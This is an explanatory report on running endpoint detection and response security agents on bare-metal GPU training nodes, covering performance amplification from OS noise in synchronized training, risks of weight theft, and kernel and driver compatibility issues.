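# Endpoint Detection and Response on Bare-Metal GPU Training Nodes

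## What does endpoint detection do, and how does a GPU training node differ from an ordinary server?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on a computer, flags suspected intrusions and lets defenders respond, for example by killing a process or isolating the machine. Anton Chuvakin coined the term in 2013, according to *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021). Companies run EDR mostly on laptops, desktops and general-purpose servers, which are the endpoints the name refers to.

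A GPU training node is a server for training large AI models. It usually holds eight graphics processors (GPUs) and works on one job together with dozens or thousands of near-identical nodes. Many of these nodes are bare metal, meaning the operating system runs directly on the hardware rather than on a hypervisor (the layer that hosts virtual machines).

EDR fits such machines poorly, and the problem predates current AI clusters. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli et al., 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that many enterprise security tools are designed for stand-alone devices and may work badly on a supercomputer. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), a NIST draft, extends that work to data centres built for AI.

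### From a process start to a response

Suppose an intruder with a stolen password logs in to an ordinary Linux server and runs a script. The script adds a line to /etc/rc.local, a file of commands that Linux can run at startup, so that the intruder's program restarts after a reboot.

The EDR program on the machine is called the agent, and the part that collects events is called the sensor. The sensor records that the script started, typically with its command line, the user account and the parent process that launched it, and then records the change to the file. The agent sends these records, called telemetry, to a central service.

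*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the path in Broadcom's Carbon Black product. One service adds details about the device to the event stream. A rule engine in the vendor's cloud then compares the events with rules written by experts. One of those rules covers this case by firing when anything modifies /etc/rc.local or two related startup directories on Linux or macOS. It fires however the intruder got permission to edit the file, so it is harder to evade than a rule that describes a particular attack script. The match produces an alert. If the service recognises the process as malicious, it tells the sensor to kill the process. Otherwise an analyst has to investigate, and can search the stored telemetry for related activity.

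Analysts' time is the scarce resource in endpoint detection. Carbon Black raises about one alert for every 1,500 events, yet one customer with many tens of thousands of endpoints still received between 38 and 82 million alerts a day over a week. Most alerts in large organisations are false, partly because administrators do some of the same things as attackers, such as editing startup files. Oliver and colleagues built a statistical filter that judges an alert by the command line behind it. It removed 82% of the false alerts and misclassified at most 0.1% of the malicious ones, but a great many alerts remained. *After the Breach* (2024) points out that attackers can also evade a rule by changing the attack slightly.

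### Antivirus scanning and network monitoring

Traditional antivirus software scans files for the signatures of known malware. It could easily miss the intrusion above, because the script might use only standard Linux commands. EDR monitors behaviour, so it has a chance of catching an attacker who misuses legitimate tools. In practice, many products do both.

File scanning is also difficult on large clusters. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues note that existing scanners mainly suit a single machine, while a supercomputer's storage can easily hold a petabyte or more, and that a scan can slow jobs using that storage. In *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) lists antivirus scanning among the standard controls that practitioners consider infeasible on supercomputers.

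Network monitoring works from outside the machine, at switches, firewalls or dedicated sensors. It can detect a large upload even after an intruder has disabled the EDR agent, but it usually can't identify the process that sent the data, and encryption hides the contents. EDR can identify the process, but it can miss the upload if its agent is disabled. Reed's *Insights from CISA’s red team findings and the evolution of EDR* describes an exercise in which a red team from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested a critical infrastructure organisation. The team found that the organisation relied heavily on EDR and lacked protection at the network level.

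### What a training node contains

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a representative GPU training node, has two Intel CPUs with 2 TB of memory and eight GPUs with a total of 2.3 TB of their own. Eight network cards, each running at 800 gigabits per second, connect the GPUs to the rest of the cluster. Two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating system, handle the storage and management networks. A small separate computer, the baseboard management controller, lets administrators switch the node on or reach its console even when the main operating system isn't running.

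The newer DGX Rubin NVL8 also has eight GPUs and pairs them with BlueField-4 DPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*. DPUs are common in NVIDIA's designs, but not every GPU training node has one. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 100 bare-metal nodes whose parts list has ten ordinary network cards per node and no DPU.

Users rarely work on these machines directly. They connect to a login node, which NVIDIA describes as a CPU-only machine for development, file management and job submission. A scheduler, often Slurm, chooses the compute nodes and starts the job on them, commonly inside a container. A container packages an application with its libraries but shares the host's operating system. Training data and saved copies of the model are kept on shared storage that every node can reach.

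The operating system is a version of Linux, Ubuntu-based on the DGX B300 and Rocky Linux at SAKURAONE. Linux confines ordinary programs to user space, where they can't directly access hardware or another program's memory. To open a file, start a process or send a packet, a program makes a system call, and the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, carries out the request. EDR sensors on Linux do much of their monitoring at or near the point where system calls enter the kernel. The GPU driver runs in the kernel as a kernel module.

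The heaviest traffic on a training node mostly bypasses the kernel because the node's network cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA). *R2CC* (2025) explains that a program first registers a region of GPU memory with the card, which then reads and writes that region directly, without copies by the CPU. A sensor in the kernel can therefore record that a training process started and opened its network device, but miss the terabytes of data transferred afterward. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that direct memory access between nodes may bypass the kernel and lose the protections it enforces.

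### Why every GPU waits for the slowest

In the simplest form of distributed training, data parallelism, each worker holds a full copy of the model. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines a worker as one GPU plus the CPU process that controls it. The CPU process matters here because the EDR agent also runs on the CPU.

Each worker receives its own share of the training examples. It runs them forward through the model to get predictions, then works backward to compute gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust each weight. The workers then add their gradients together in a collective operation, a communication step that finishes only when every participant has taken part. Finally each worker updates its weights and moves on. If worker *i* needs time *c*ᵢ to compute and loses *d*ᵢ to interruptions, the step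 takes roughly

*T* = max(*c*₁ + *d*₁, …, *c*ₙ + *d*ₙ) + *s*

where *s* is the time for communication and the update. The maximum is the awkward part. An ordinary web server that pauses for 50 milliseconds delays its own visitors. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training job on 60 nodes with 480 GPUs, and there a 50-millisecond pause on one node could idle the other 472 GPUs, a loss of nearly 24 GPU-seconds. Two nodes that pause at the same moment cost about as much as one. If they pause in different steps, the job pays twice.

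Real jobs synchronize far more often than once per step. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so engineers split individual layers across GPUs and divide the sequence of layers into stages. According to Lin and colleagues, a slow worker in one layer group delays its stage and therefore its pipeline, which then delays all the other pipelines when they combine gradients. A single step typically involves hundreds of collective calls, according to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026). NVIDIA's communication library makes all the GPUs in a group synchronize before each collective, as *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025) explains. The formula ignores that communication can overlap with computation and absorb a short delay.

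Slow workers, or stragglers, are common. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, and found that stragglers made 42.5% of them at least 10% slower. The bigger causes included uneven division of the work and pauses for garbage collection, when a program stops to reclaim unused memory. Faults in the servers' hardware or software were not a significant cause.

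This probably doesn't rule out background software as a cause of stragglers, because large jobs on that cluster had whole servers to themselves and showed no stragglers from competition for resources. A security agent would introduce some of that competition. The garbage collection result also shows that a pause in ordinary software can hold up a whole GPU job. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025) attributes stragglers in its own setting to imbalances in CPU and bandwidth use, with training delays of 32%. An EDR agent uses both CPU time and bandwidth, so it could plausibly cause stragglers in the same way. These studies were not about security agents, so the size of the effect would need to be measured.

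### What an intruder could reach

An attacker's most obvious target is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Lablup's cluster trained a model with 102 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 204 GB, which would fit in the roughly 1.5 TB of GPU memory on one node. The job spread each copy of the model over ten nodes, so a single node stored only about a tenth of it. But this kind of training gathers the missing parameters onto each GPU as the computation needs them, so someone in full control of one node could still, in principle, collect the whole model as the parameters arrived.

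Copying a checkpoint is an easier way to obtain the model. Training jobs regularly save these complete snapshots so that they can restart from them. Lablup's job wrote one to shared storage about every two and a quarter hours during its main phase. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes a checkpoint as both a recovery mechanism and "a portable copy of the model".

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that weights are unusually defensible because terabyte-sized files are hard to smuggle out unnoticed. That argument is reasonable at the data centre's outer boundary but has little force inside the cluster, where 204 GB crosses one 400-gigabit link in about four seconds. Even at the boundary, size may protect less than hoped. Yee, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, reports on someone offering for sale more than 10 petabytes of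 data allegedly stolen from the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin.

Besides the weights, attackers can target the training code on the node, which may contain methods that competitors lack. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats such methods as a separate asset to protect. Attackers can also target the credentials that jobs often carry for storage and code repositories.

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that root access (full administrative control in Linux) on one compute node may be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster, depending on the configuration. This is partly because the shared file system usually relies on each node's operating system to enforce permissions. An intruder who controls that operating system may be able to read other people's files by claiming to be them.

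Compute nodes normally have no direct connection to the internet, so an attacker has to reach them indirectly, such as through a stolen login or a poisoned software package inside a job. Many attackers could do this, but their skill varies enormously. The RAND Corporation's 2024 report on protecting weights (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) identifies 38 attack vectors and sets out five security levels, according to the summary in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The top level concerns priority operations by the world's most capable state institutions, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for it. An endpoint agent that stops a criminal with a stolen password may do very little against such an adversary.

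### The missing observer beneath the operating system

On a virtual machine, the hypervisor runs below the guest operating system. It can read the guest's memory or pause the guest for inspection, and an intruder with root inside the guest can't simply switch the hypervisor off. Cloud operators can use the hypervisor for security monitoring, though they don't necessarily do so.

A bare-metal node has no hypervisor to isolate the detection agent from an intruder. Both depend on the same kernel, so an intruder who gains root can try to stop the agent, block its reports or feed it false information. Containers don't help much, because they share that kernel too.

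A few devices outside the host operating system can still monitor the node, but each provides only a partial view. The management controller can restart the node but has no ordinary way to list its running processes. Switches carry the node's traffic but have no information about the programs that produce it. A DPU is more promising because it runs its own operating system. On the DGX B300, however, the DPUs serve the storage and management networks, while traffic between GPUs on different nodes goes through the other eight network cards.

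### Requirements that pull against each other

A defender wants an agent that sees everything and that an intruder can't disable, while the people running the training job want steady speed and no crashes. It's hard to have all of this at once.

More visibility generally means more work for the CPU. Industry participants in *Are we there yet?* (2023), a survey about a form of EDR that links events into chains of cause and effect, expected it to slow a machine by less than 5.2% on average and use under 160 MB of memory. That much memory is trivial on a node with 2 TB, but the slowdown is harder to interpret. If all 5.2% carried through to a 480-GPU job, it would waste the equivalent of 25 GPUs. The average also doesn't capture timing, and an agent with a tiny average load could still slow the job through brief bursts that hit different nodes at different moments.

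Operators do accept some background software. Each node in Lablup's cluster runs four small monitoring programs, which a central system polls every 30 seconds. That is often enough to track hardware health, but it would miss a malicious process that ran for ten seconds.

Tamper resistance conflicts with stability. A sensor deeper in the kernel is harder for an intruder to remove, but a bug there can crash the node, and losing one node can stop the whole job. On Lablup's cluster, reloading a checkpoint took a median of 31 minutes, and the job also lost any progress made since the last save.

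The "response" half of EDR can cause the same disruption even when the software works as designed. Killing a process on a false alert interrupts one person on a laptop, but halts 480 GPUs if the process is a training worker. Operators therefore have good reason to turn automatic responses off, which gives a real intruder more time.

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues recommend measuring the performance penalty of each tool and applying different controls to different types of node. Defenders of a training cluster can also compare its nodes with each other because, unlike the machines on an office network, they run the same workload at the same time. Lablup used this method to look for failing GPUs across 60 nodes, and in one case the number of runnable processes on the faulty node fell to zero while the numbers on the others held steady. A similar comparison might expose an unexpected program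 on a single node, but it would miss an intruder on all 60.

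## How much can a security agent slow a synchronized training job?

How much an agent slows a synchronized job depends more on the length and timing of its interruptions than on its average CPU use. Supercomputing researchers call such interruptions operating system noise, or jitter, and have studied them for more than twenty years, mostly on machines without GPUs.

### How small delays add up

Suppose that a job runs on *N* nodes, and that in each step every node has an independent probability *p* of losing a time *d* to its agent. One node avoids any delay with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Otherwise the job loses *d*, since several late nodes cost no more than one. The expected delay per step is therefore

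*d* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ)

In a job with 1,000 nodes, 10 ms interruptions, *p* = 0.001 and steps that normally last one second, each node loses 10 ms about every 1,000 seconds. That is an average load of 0.001%, which no administrator would notice. But 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37, so 63% of steps contain at least one interruption. The job loses an average of 6.3 ms per step, or 0.63%. With eight GPUs per node, that is like leaving 50 of the 8,000 GPUs idle.

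In small jobs the loss grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes, and 100 nodes would lose about 0.095%. It levels off once nearly every step contains an interruption. At 10,000 nodes the job loses 1%, the full 10 ms in every step. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a model of training time from Meta, uses a more general version of this calculation. It multiplies the probabilities that each parallel operation has finished by a given time to get the probability that all of them have.

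The table applies the formula to four patterns of interruption, again with 1,000 nodes and one-second steps.

| Interruption on every node | Average load per node | Job's loss if nodes pause independently | Job's loss if all nodes pause together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms in every step | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 ms about every 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 ms about every 1,000 seconds | 0.001% | 0.63% | 0.001% |
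| 500 ms about once an hour | 0.014% | 12% | 0.014% |

The last row could describe a burst of file scanning. Such a burst uses far less CPU time than the steady load in the first row, but slows the job about 24 times as much if the nodes scan at different times.

The loss is somewhat higher in real jobs, because two nodes that pause in the same step may hold up different collectives. In the 10 ms example, this raises the loss from 0.63% towards 1%, which is the loss if every interruption delays the job separately.

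### Why the real loss may be smaller

The formula applies only when an interruption on the CPU stops the GPU. Often it doesn't, because the CPU process usually queues GPU operations ahead of time. (These operations are also called kernels, but they are unrelated to the operating system's kernel.) *Chopper* (2025), a paper on profiling GPU training, explains that a slow CPU adds no delay if it launches the next operation before the previous one ends. The queue therefore protects best against short interruptions. If the GPU has 20 ms of work queued, a 10 ms interruption adds no delay, but a 500 ms interruption adds 480 ms. Launch delays also matter less with larger batches and longer sequences, presumably because each operation then takes longer.

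Python's garbage collector shows what happens when the queue runs out. At ByteDance, Lin and colleagues found that a collection could stop a training process from launching new work for hundreds of milliseconds. Different processes paused in different steps, so engineers switched off automatic collection and made every process collect at the same time, once every 500 steps. A job with 128 data-parallel groups then ran 12.6% faster. Some of the gain may have come from collecting less often rather than from synchronizing the pauses, but the result fits the last two columns of the table.

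If a node would have reached a collective early, an interruption may only use up time it would have spent waiting for the others. Lin and colleagues note that data-parallel communication overlaps heavily with computation, so it tolerates more delay than communication between pipeline stages, much of which cannot overlap with other work.

### Operating system noise on supercomputers

The classic case of amplified noise is ASCI Q, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that was then the world's second-fastest supercomputer. In *The Case of the Missing Supercomputer Performance*, Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin (2003) investigated why the fluid simulation SAGE took twice as long per cycle on 4,096 processors as their model predicted. The extra time appeared in allreduce, the operation that combines numbers from all processes, so the network seemed the likely cause, but making allreduce seven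 times faster barely improved SAGE's performance.

A better clue was that the problem occurred only when SAGE used all four processors in each node. When SAGE left one free, background programs could run on it. On more than 256 nodes, SAGE was faster with three processors per node than with four.

The team then gave every processor a calculation that should have lasted exactly 1,000 seconds. No processor took more than 2.5% longer, which seemed far too little to explain a doubling. When they split the calculation into a million pieces of 1 ms and combined the results by node, they found regular interruptions. On every node, the resource manager started a daemon (a background program) every 30 seconds, which froze a process for 15 or 18 ms. On one node in every 32, other management software caused a freeze of about 335 ms each minute.

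Petrini and colleagues removed about ten daemons from all nodes, halved the resource manager's monitoring frequency, and moved some of the heavier daemons onto a single node in each group of 32. They also stopped running SAGE on two management nodes in each group. SAGE's average processing rate was then 75% higher than an estimate for the unmodified machine, and its best cycles were more than twice as fast, even with 512 fewer processors. None of the daemons they named was a security product, but one they removed, snmpd, is a standard monitoring service.

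They also found that interruptions slow a program most when they last roughly as long as the time between its synchronizations. When a test program synchronized continuously, brief kernel activity caused 66% of the slowdown. When it computed for 5 ms between synchronizations, interruptions longer than 18 ms caused 52%. A training step lasts seconds, so long, rare interruptions probably slow training more than short ones do, though short ones still have some effect because each step contains collectives.

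Hoefler, Schneider and Lumsdaine (2010), in *Characterizing the Influence of System Noise on Large-Scale Applications by Simulation*, extended this work to larger systems. They recorded noise on four kinds of supercomputer and injected it into simulations of collectives with up to 1 million processes and of three scientific applications with up to 32,000. A network ten times faster did not help the applications scale, because noise had become the bottleneck. The size at which this happened varied between systems and depended on the noise pattern. Co-scheduling, which makes the interruptions coincide across nodes, prevented any significant slowdown.

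These are simulations, but the simulator is fairly accurate, with an error below 2% for full applications, according to a page of the study reproduced in Bhatele's *Lecture 17*. The same page explains how collectives can absorb noise. For instance, when a broadcast spreads through a tree of processes, interrupting a process that is still waiting for its message causes little delay.

ASCI Q's processors did the simulation's arithmetic, so a daemon running on them took time directly from the simulation. On a GPU training node, the GPUs do most of the arithmetic, and the CPU often has cores to spare. The amplification still applies, but only to interruptions that the queue of GPU work doesn't absorb.

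### What slows GPU training today

Researchers have traced most of the slow steps they could explain to networks, GPUs or the training program itself, and the network is the largest cause in several studies. In *GREYHOUND*, Wu, Wang and colleagues examined a month of traces from a shared cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. Of 27 large jobs, each on 512 to 1,024 GPUs, 16 slowed down at some point, and completion took 1.34 times as long on average. Network congestion explained 13 of the 16 cases, and both network and GPU problems contributed to the other three.

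Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele, in *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers*, ran two scientific and two AI applications repeatedly for four months, on 64 nodes each of the American supercomputers Perlmutter and Frontier. On Frontier, one of the AI applications took up to 2.6 times as long as in its best run. Most of the variation arose in collective communication. For one of the scientific codes, run time had almost no correlation with the number of slow GPUs in the job (0.07 and 0.08 on the two machines). For the other, run time correlated at 0.55 and 0.60 with the number of nodes that certain other users occupied. This is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those users for their correlation with slow runs. Still, an update to Frontier's network software made one application's run times noticeably steadier, which also suggests that the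 network contributed to the variation.

GPUs of the same model also run at different speeds. Golden and colleagues timed identical matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs at Meta and found differences of up to 14%, largely because heat and power limits changed the clock frequency. In a training job on more than 64,000 GPUs, the median step took 18.8 seconds and the slowest 5% took at least 19.3. *EROICA* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a job on 2,560 GPUs took nine seconds per step instead of five, partly because some GPUs were throttling. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) reports that fixing the clock frequency on a four-GPU node reduced the time GPUs spent waiting for one another but did not eliminate it, and that lower frequencies slowed training by up to 14%.

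The training program itself can slow a job. In 39.3% of the slow jobs that Lin and colleagues studied, most of the slowdown came from the last pipeline stage, which often had more work than the others. Uneven sequence lengths affected 21.4%. Individual faulty workers accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the slow jobs, but those jobs took about three times as long as they should have.

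CPU contention appears less often. Wu and colleagues found none in their large jobs, which had whole nodes to themselves, but they did find it in small test jobs that could share a node with other people's work. It caused four of the six slowdowns among 392 single-node jobs, and in one case it cut throughput by as much as 21.6%. *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* gives the CPU a bigger role in slowdowns and reports no stragglers from GPU computation across 350 jobs. However, its evidence about the CPU is correlational, and only 13.8% of the correlation coefficients for CPU use reached 0.5.

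The case closest to a security agent is a network monitor that slowed a training job at Tencent. *Holmes* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers three months of training jobs on 352 to 8,192 GPUs. On 8,192 GPUs, 17% of steps took at least 10% longer than average, and the job lost about 32 hours in a month. Network faults caused 41.6% of the sudden spikes in step time, and GPU execution caused 34.6%. But in a 4,096-GPU job, throughput fell by 16.72% and stayed down, equivalent to losing about 685 GPUs. After several hours, engineers found that a new release of the company's own network monitor was repeatedly scanning the GPU communication library's ports and competing with the job for CPU cores.

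This was a faulty release, so it is weak evidence of an agent's normal overhead. But it shows that a monitoring program on only some of the machines can slow thousands of GPUs without crashing anything. EDR vendors update their agents regularly, so an update could plausibly bring a similar fault to a training cluster.

### Why the studies neither blame nor clear agents

Most of these methods would miss a small, steady loss. Wu and colleagues treated changes in step time below 10% as ordinary jitter. Yao and colleagues normally counted only steps at least 10% longer than average, and Lin and colleagues used a similar threshold for whole jobs. The 0.63% loss in the worked example is far below all of these thresholds. An agent that runs on every node from the start also becomes part of the baseline, so comparing a job's steps or workers with one another can't reveal the full slowdown it causes.

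Another limitation of Lin and colleagues' method is that their traces omit CPU operations, including data loading. This usually doesn't matter, because the GPU is busy while the CPU works. Their simulated step times differed from the real ones by a median of 1.3%, mainly because of CPU work that delayed the next GPU operation. They discarded jobs in which the difference exceeded 5%, so they may have excluded some of the jobs that a background program would have slowed the most.

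A late node can also be mistaken for a slow network. The GPUs on the other nodes wait for it inside the collective, so the collective's measured duration grows even if the network is working properly. ASCI Q's allreduce had the same problem. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) demonstrates the effect during inference rather than training. Cutting the CPU cores from 32 to 6 changed the duration of GPU computations by less than 1%, but the GPUs spent much more of their time waiting in collectives. Common monitoring tools count this waiting as activity, so the GPUs still looked busy.

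Wei and colleagues' timings of collective operations may therefore include some time spent waiting for late nodes. Wu and colleagues have firmer evidence for congestion, at least in the test job they describe in detail, because the network cards reported a surge of congestion signals just as throughput fell.

None of this is evidence that agents cause a hidden loss, and some monitors add little overhead. Wu and colleagues' detector, which intercepts calls to the communication library on every node, slowed training by less than 1%. *Arhuaco* (2018) describes a research security system that monitors system calls from containers. The system slowed batches of jobs from a physics experiment by at most 2.5%, compared with running them in containers without it. Those jobs ran independently, however, so the test couldn't show whether synchronization amplifies the slowdown.

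### The missing measurement

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much a commercial security agent slows multi-node GPU training. An operator with a large cluster could run the experiment without much difficulty.

To measure the slowdown, the operator would run the same training job on the same nodes with and without the agent, switching every few hours. A single before-and-after comparison would be unreliable, since Wei and colleagues saw performance change with other users' jobs and with a software update. The agent would need its production settings, because testing it with most features turned off would understate the slowdown. The operator would also need to repeat the test at several sizes, perhaps 8, 64 and 512 nodes, because a single-node test can't measure how much synchronization amplifies the slowdown.

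A steady loss should be fairly easy to detect. If step times varied about as much as in Golden and colleagues' largest job and the steps were independent, around 60 steps in each condition would put a 0.63% loss three standard errors above zero. A 0.1% loss would take about 2,300 steps per condition, or 12 hours at 18.8 seconds a step. Losses from rare events are harder to detect, because a test of an agent that scans once a day has to run for many days or trigger the scans deliberately.

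The test should also cover times when the agent has more work to do, such as a job launch, which starts many processes at once, or a checkpoint, which writes large files. It is also useful to test an agent update and a lost connection to the vendor's servers, after which the agent may have a backlog to send.

To find the cause of any slowdown, the operator would record when each node enters each collective and when the agent runs on that node. If the agent is responsible, late arrivals should follow its bursts of activity. The operator could check the method by running a dummy program with known pauses. Lin and colleagues validated their simulator in a similar way, by deliberately slowing one worker with extra matrix multiplications. Running the agent on only one node, and then on all of them, would separate its basic overhead from the amplification.

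### What each mitigation gives up

Reserving CPU cores for the agent is the modern version of ASCI Q's spare processor, but it takes a much smaller share of the node. The spare processor was a quarter of each ASCI Q node's computing power, whereas two reserved cores would be about 1% of the few hundred in each of ByteDance's training servers. However, training also uses the CPU to load data, write checkpoints and coordinate the GPUs. Liu, Patni and colleagues (2026), in *Guard*, found at Amazon that the wrong settings for CPU clock frequency and cores per job could reduce training throughput by up to 15% with the same GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, needed substantially more CPU than other models. An operator would therefore have to check each type of job before reserving cores.

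Even reserving a CPU core for the process that launches GPU work doesn't fully isolate that process. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) reports a test of this setup in which other programs kept the rest of the machine busy. For four AI models, the time per run still varied by 1.05 to 2.15 ms. A fifth model normally took about 0.8 ms but stalled once for 98 ms. The interference came through the operating system kernel, the GPU driver and the memory system, which all the cores share. The test used small real-time workloads with little work queued ahead. With more work queued, a training job would probably absorb most of the smaller variations, but perhaps not a 98 ms stall.

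Reserving cores moves only the agent's separate processes. When a sensor hooks a system call, its code still runs on whichever core made the call, including the training program's own cores. Benchmarks of eBPF probes measure the overhead of these hooks.

A CPU limit is easier to set up. Linux can restrict a group of processes to, for example, 5% of one core, usually measured over periods of 100 ms. The agent can still use its 5 ms all at once, so the limit caps its average load but does less to prevent interruptions. A strict limit also slows the agent most when it has the most events to process, which may be during an attack. It could then raise alerts late or drop events. Some agents block a program until they have checked a file, so limiting their CPU time could make the training job wait longer.

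Giving the agent a lower priority than the job has similar drawbacks. Petrini and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on an IBM machine. Raising the application's priority above the daemons' reduced the longer interruptions. Raising it further also reduced the short ones, but made the system unstable because the application could then block work that the operating system needed to finish.

Operators can scan nodes between jobs instead of during training. Nodes already leave service for other checks, and a security scan could run during the same break. Guard, for example, tests the speed of suspect nodes offline before returning them to the pool. Liu and colleagues report that their combination of monitoring and node selection cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10. A large training run can last for months, though, so an intruder could enter and leave between scans, and a malicious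 program that exists only in memory may disappear when the job ends. Operators who scan between jobs can therefore skip routine file scans during training, but they still need live monitoring of processes and logins.

Another option is for the agents to pause the job on every node at once. In the table's last row, this reduces the loss from 12% to 0.014%. The agents would need synchronized clocks or a signal from the training program, and ordinary endpoint products aren't designed around training steps. Coordinated garbage collection, a similar technique, has seen limited use even at ByteDance because users must tune the interval for each job. Synchronized pauses also suit only work that can wait, such as scans and updates. An agent can't wait for the next scheduled pause to record a suspicious process, and an intruder could use a predictable scan schedule to decide when to hide.

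## Why do kernels, GPU drivers and file systems conflict with security agents?

Linux keeps a stable interface for ordinary programs, so a program compiled ten years ago will usually still run, but it has no stable interface for code inside the kernel. Kernel developers rename functions and rearrange data structures between versions, and anyone who maintains a kernel module that uses them has to adapt and recompile it.

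A GPU training node usually has several components of this kind before anyone installs a security agent. They include the GPU driver, the RDMA software for the network cards, and often the client for a parallel file system, which spreads shared files over many storage servers. The node runs one kernel at a time, so that kernel must be compatible with all of them. The agent adds another compatibility requirement, and it comes from another supplier with its own release schedule.

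### How an agent attaches to Linux

A kernel module gives the agent the deepest access, letting it block an operation before it completes and inspect the kernel's own data structures. The module is also the most tightly tied to the kernel version. Broadcom's *Linux Kernel Module (KMOD) update notification June 8th 2026* (2026) lists a Symantec server agent's newly supported kernels by full build number, such as 6.12.0-203.76.7.1. Some agents instead compile their module on the node, which requires kernel headers, the files that describe that kernel's internal interfaces.

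The audit subsystem is the kernel's built-in logging facility. An administrator loads rules that name the system calls or files to record, and the kernel passes matching records to a background program, usually auditd. This requires a kernel with auditing enabled but no extra module. All programs share one set of rules, so two security tools can interfere with each other. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint used to collect many of its events this way. It now uses eBPF, which Microsoft says uses less CPU and memory and causes fewer conflicts. Where eBPF isn't available, recent versions fall back to netlink, a message channel between the kernel and ordinary programs.

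Antivirus scanners often use fanotify, a Linux kernel interface for monitoring files. The man page *fanotify(7)* distinguishes notification events, which let the program accessing the file continue, from permission events, which make it wait until the scanner allows or refuses access. The kernel may merge similar notification events, but it never merges permission events, so the scanner must answer each one.

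Two scanners that use permission events can block each other, for example if each opens a file that the other has to approve. Microsoft doesn't support running Defender beside another fanotify-based security product and warns that the system may hang. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) and Fedora, it makes an exception for fapolicyd, which allows only approved programs to run. In other cases, administrators can avoid the conflict by setting Defender's antivirus component to passive mode.

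eBPF, which runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel, spares the vendor from building a module for every kernel. Sysdig's *Understand Agent Drivers* gives the requirements for one container security agent: its newer eBPF driver needs kernel 5.8 but no headers, while its module works from kernel 3.10 but needs them. The dependence on the kernel doesn't vanish entirely. According to Red Hat's *Falcon Sensor pre-7.23 Fails Network Containment on RHEL9.6 and RHEL10*, a change to the kernel's eBPF checker left older versions of CrowdStrike's agent unable to isolate a machine from the network.

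A security agent can depend on the kernel's configuration as well as its version. Defender's isolation feature needs the iptables firewall and a kernel option for filtering traffic by the account that sent it. A stripped-down compute image might lack either, in which case the agent could detect an intrusion but not isolate the node.

### One upgrade on a DGX B300

DGX OS is NVIDIA's customised version of Ubuntu for its own servers. The table lists the versions for a DGX B300, from the first release that supported it to DGX OS 8. They come from NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for DGX OS 7 and *Release Notes* (2026) for DGX OS 8. The lower rows compare these versions with the support lists for Lustre, a parallel file system common on supercomputers, and for two EDR products.

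| Component | DGX OS 7.3.0 (October 2025) | DGX OS 8.0.0 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Ubuntu 24.04 | Ubuntu 26.04 |
| Kernel | 6.8.0-86-generic | 7.0.0-1010-nvidia |
| GPU driver | 580.95.05 | 595.91.07 |
| RDMA stack (DOCA-OFED) | 3.1.0 | 3.4.1 |
| Lustre 2.17 client | Kernel series on the list | Not on the list |
| Microsoft Defender | Supported | Not on the June 2026 list |
| Cortex XDR | Supported by agents 8.7-CE, 9.0 and later | Requires agent 9.1 or later |

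Of the components that matched before the upgrade, the GPU driver and RDMA stack cause the least trouble afterward, because NVIDIA bundles them with the new kernel. The network cards also need matching firmware. NVIDIA advises upgrading a few systems first, since the new RDMA stack can affect applications that depend on it.

Lustre is harder, because Lustre Wiki's *Lustre 2.17.0 Changelog* and an early draft of its *Lustre 2.18.0 Changelog* both list a client for Ubuntu 24.04 with kernel 6.8 but for no newer Ubuntu. AWS lists a client for kernel 7.0 on Ubuntu 24.04 for its own Lustre service, so one is evidently possible. An operator elsewhere would have to build and test one, or find a storage vendor who will.

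Palo Alto Networks' *Linux* lists Ubuntu 26.04 for Cortex XDR from agent version 9.1, so a cluster still on 9.0 has to update the agent before the operating system. In June 2026, the latest Ubuntu version on Microsoft's list for Defender was 24.04, and Microsoft does not support versions that aren't on the list. A cluster that depends on Defender would have to wait for a newer list or run the agent without support.

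A node that can't mount its file system can't train, so somebody will fix it that day. A half-working agent is easier to miss because it doesn't stop training. If the components can't all be ready in time, operators will probably go ahead without a fully working agent.

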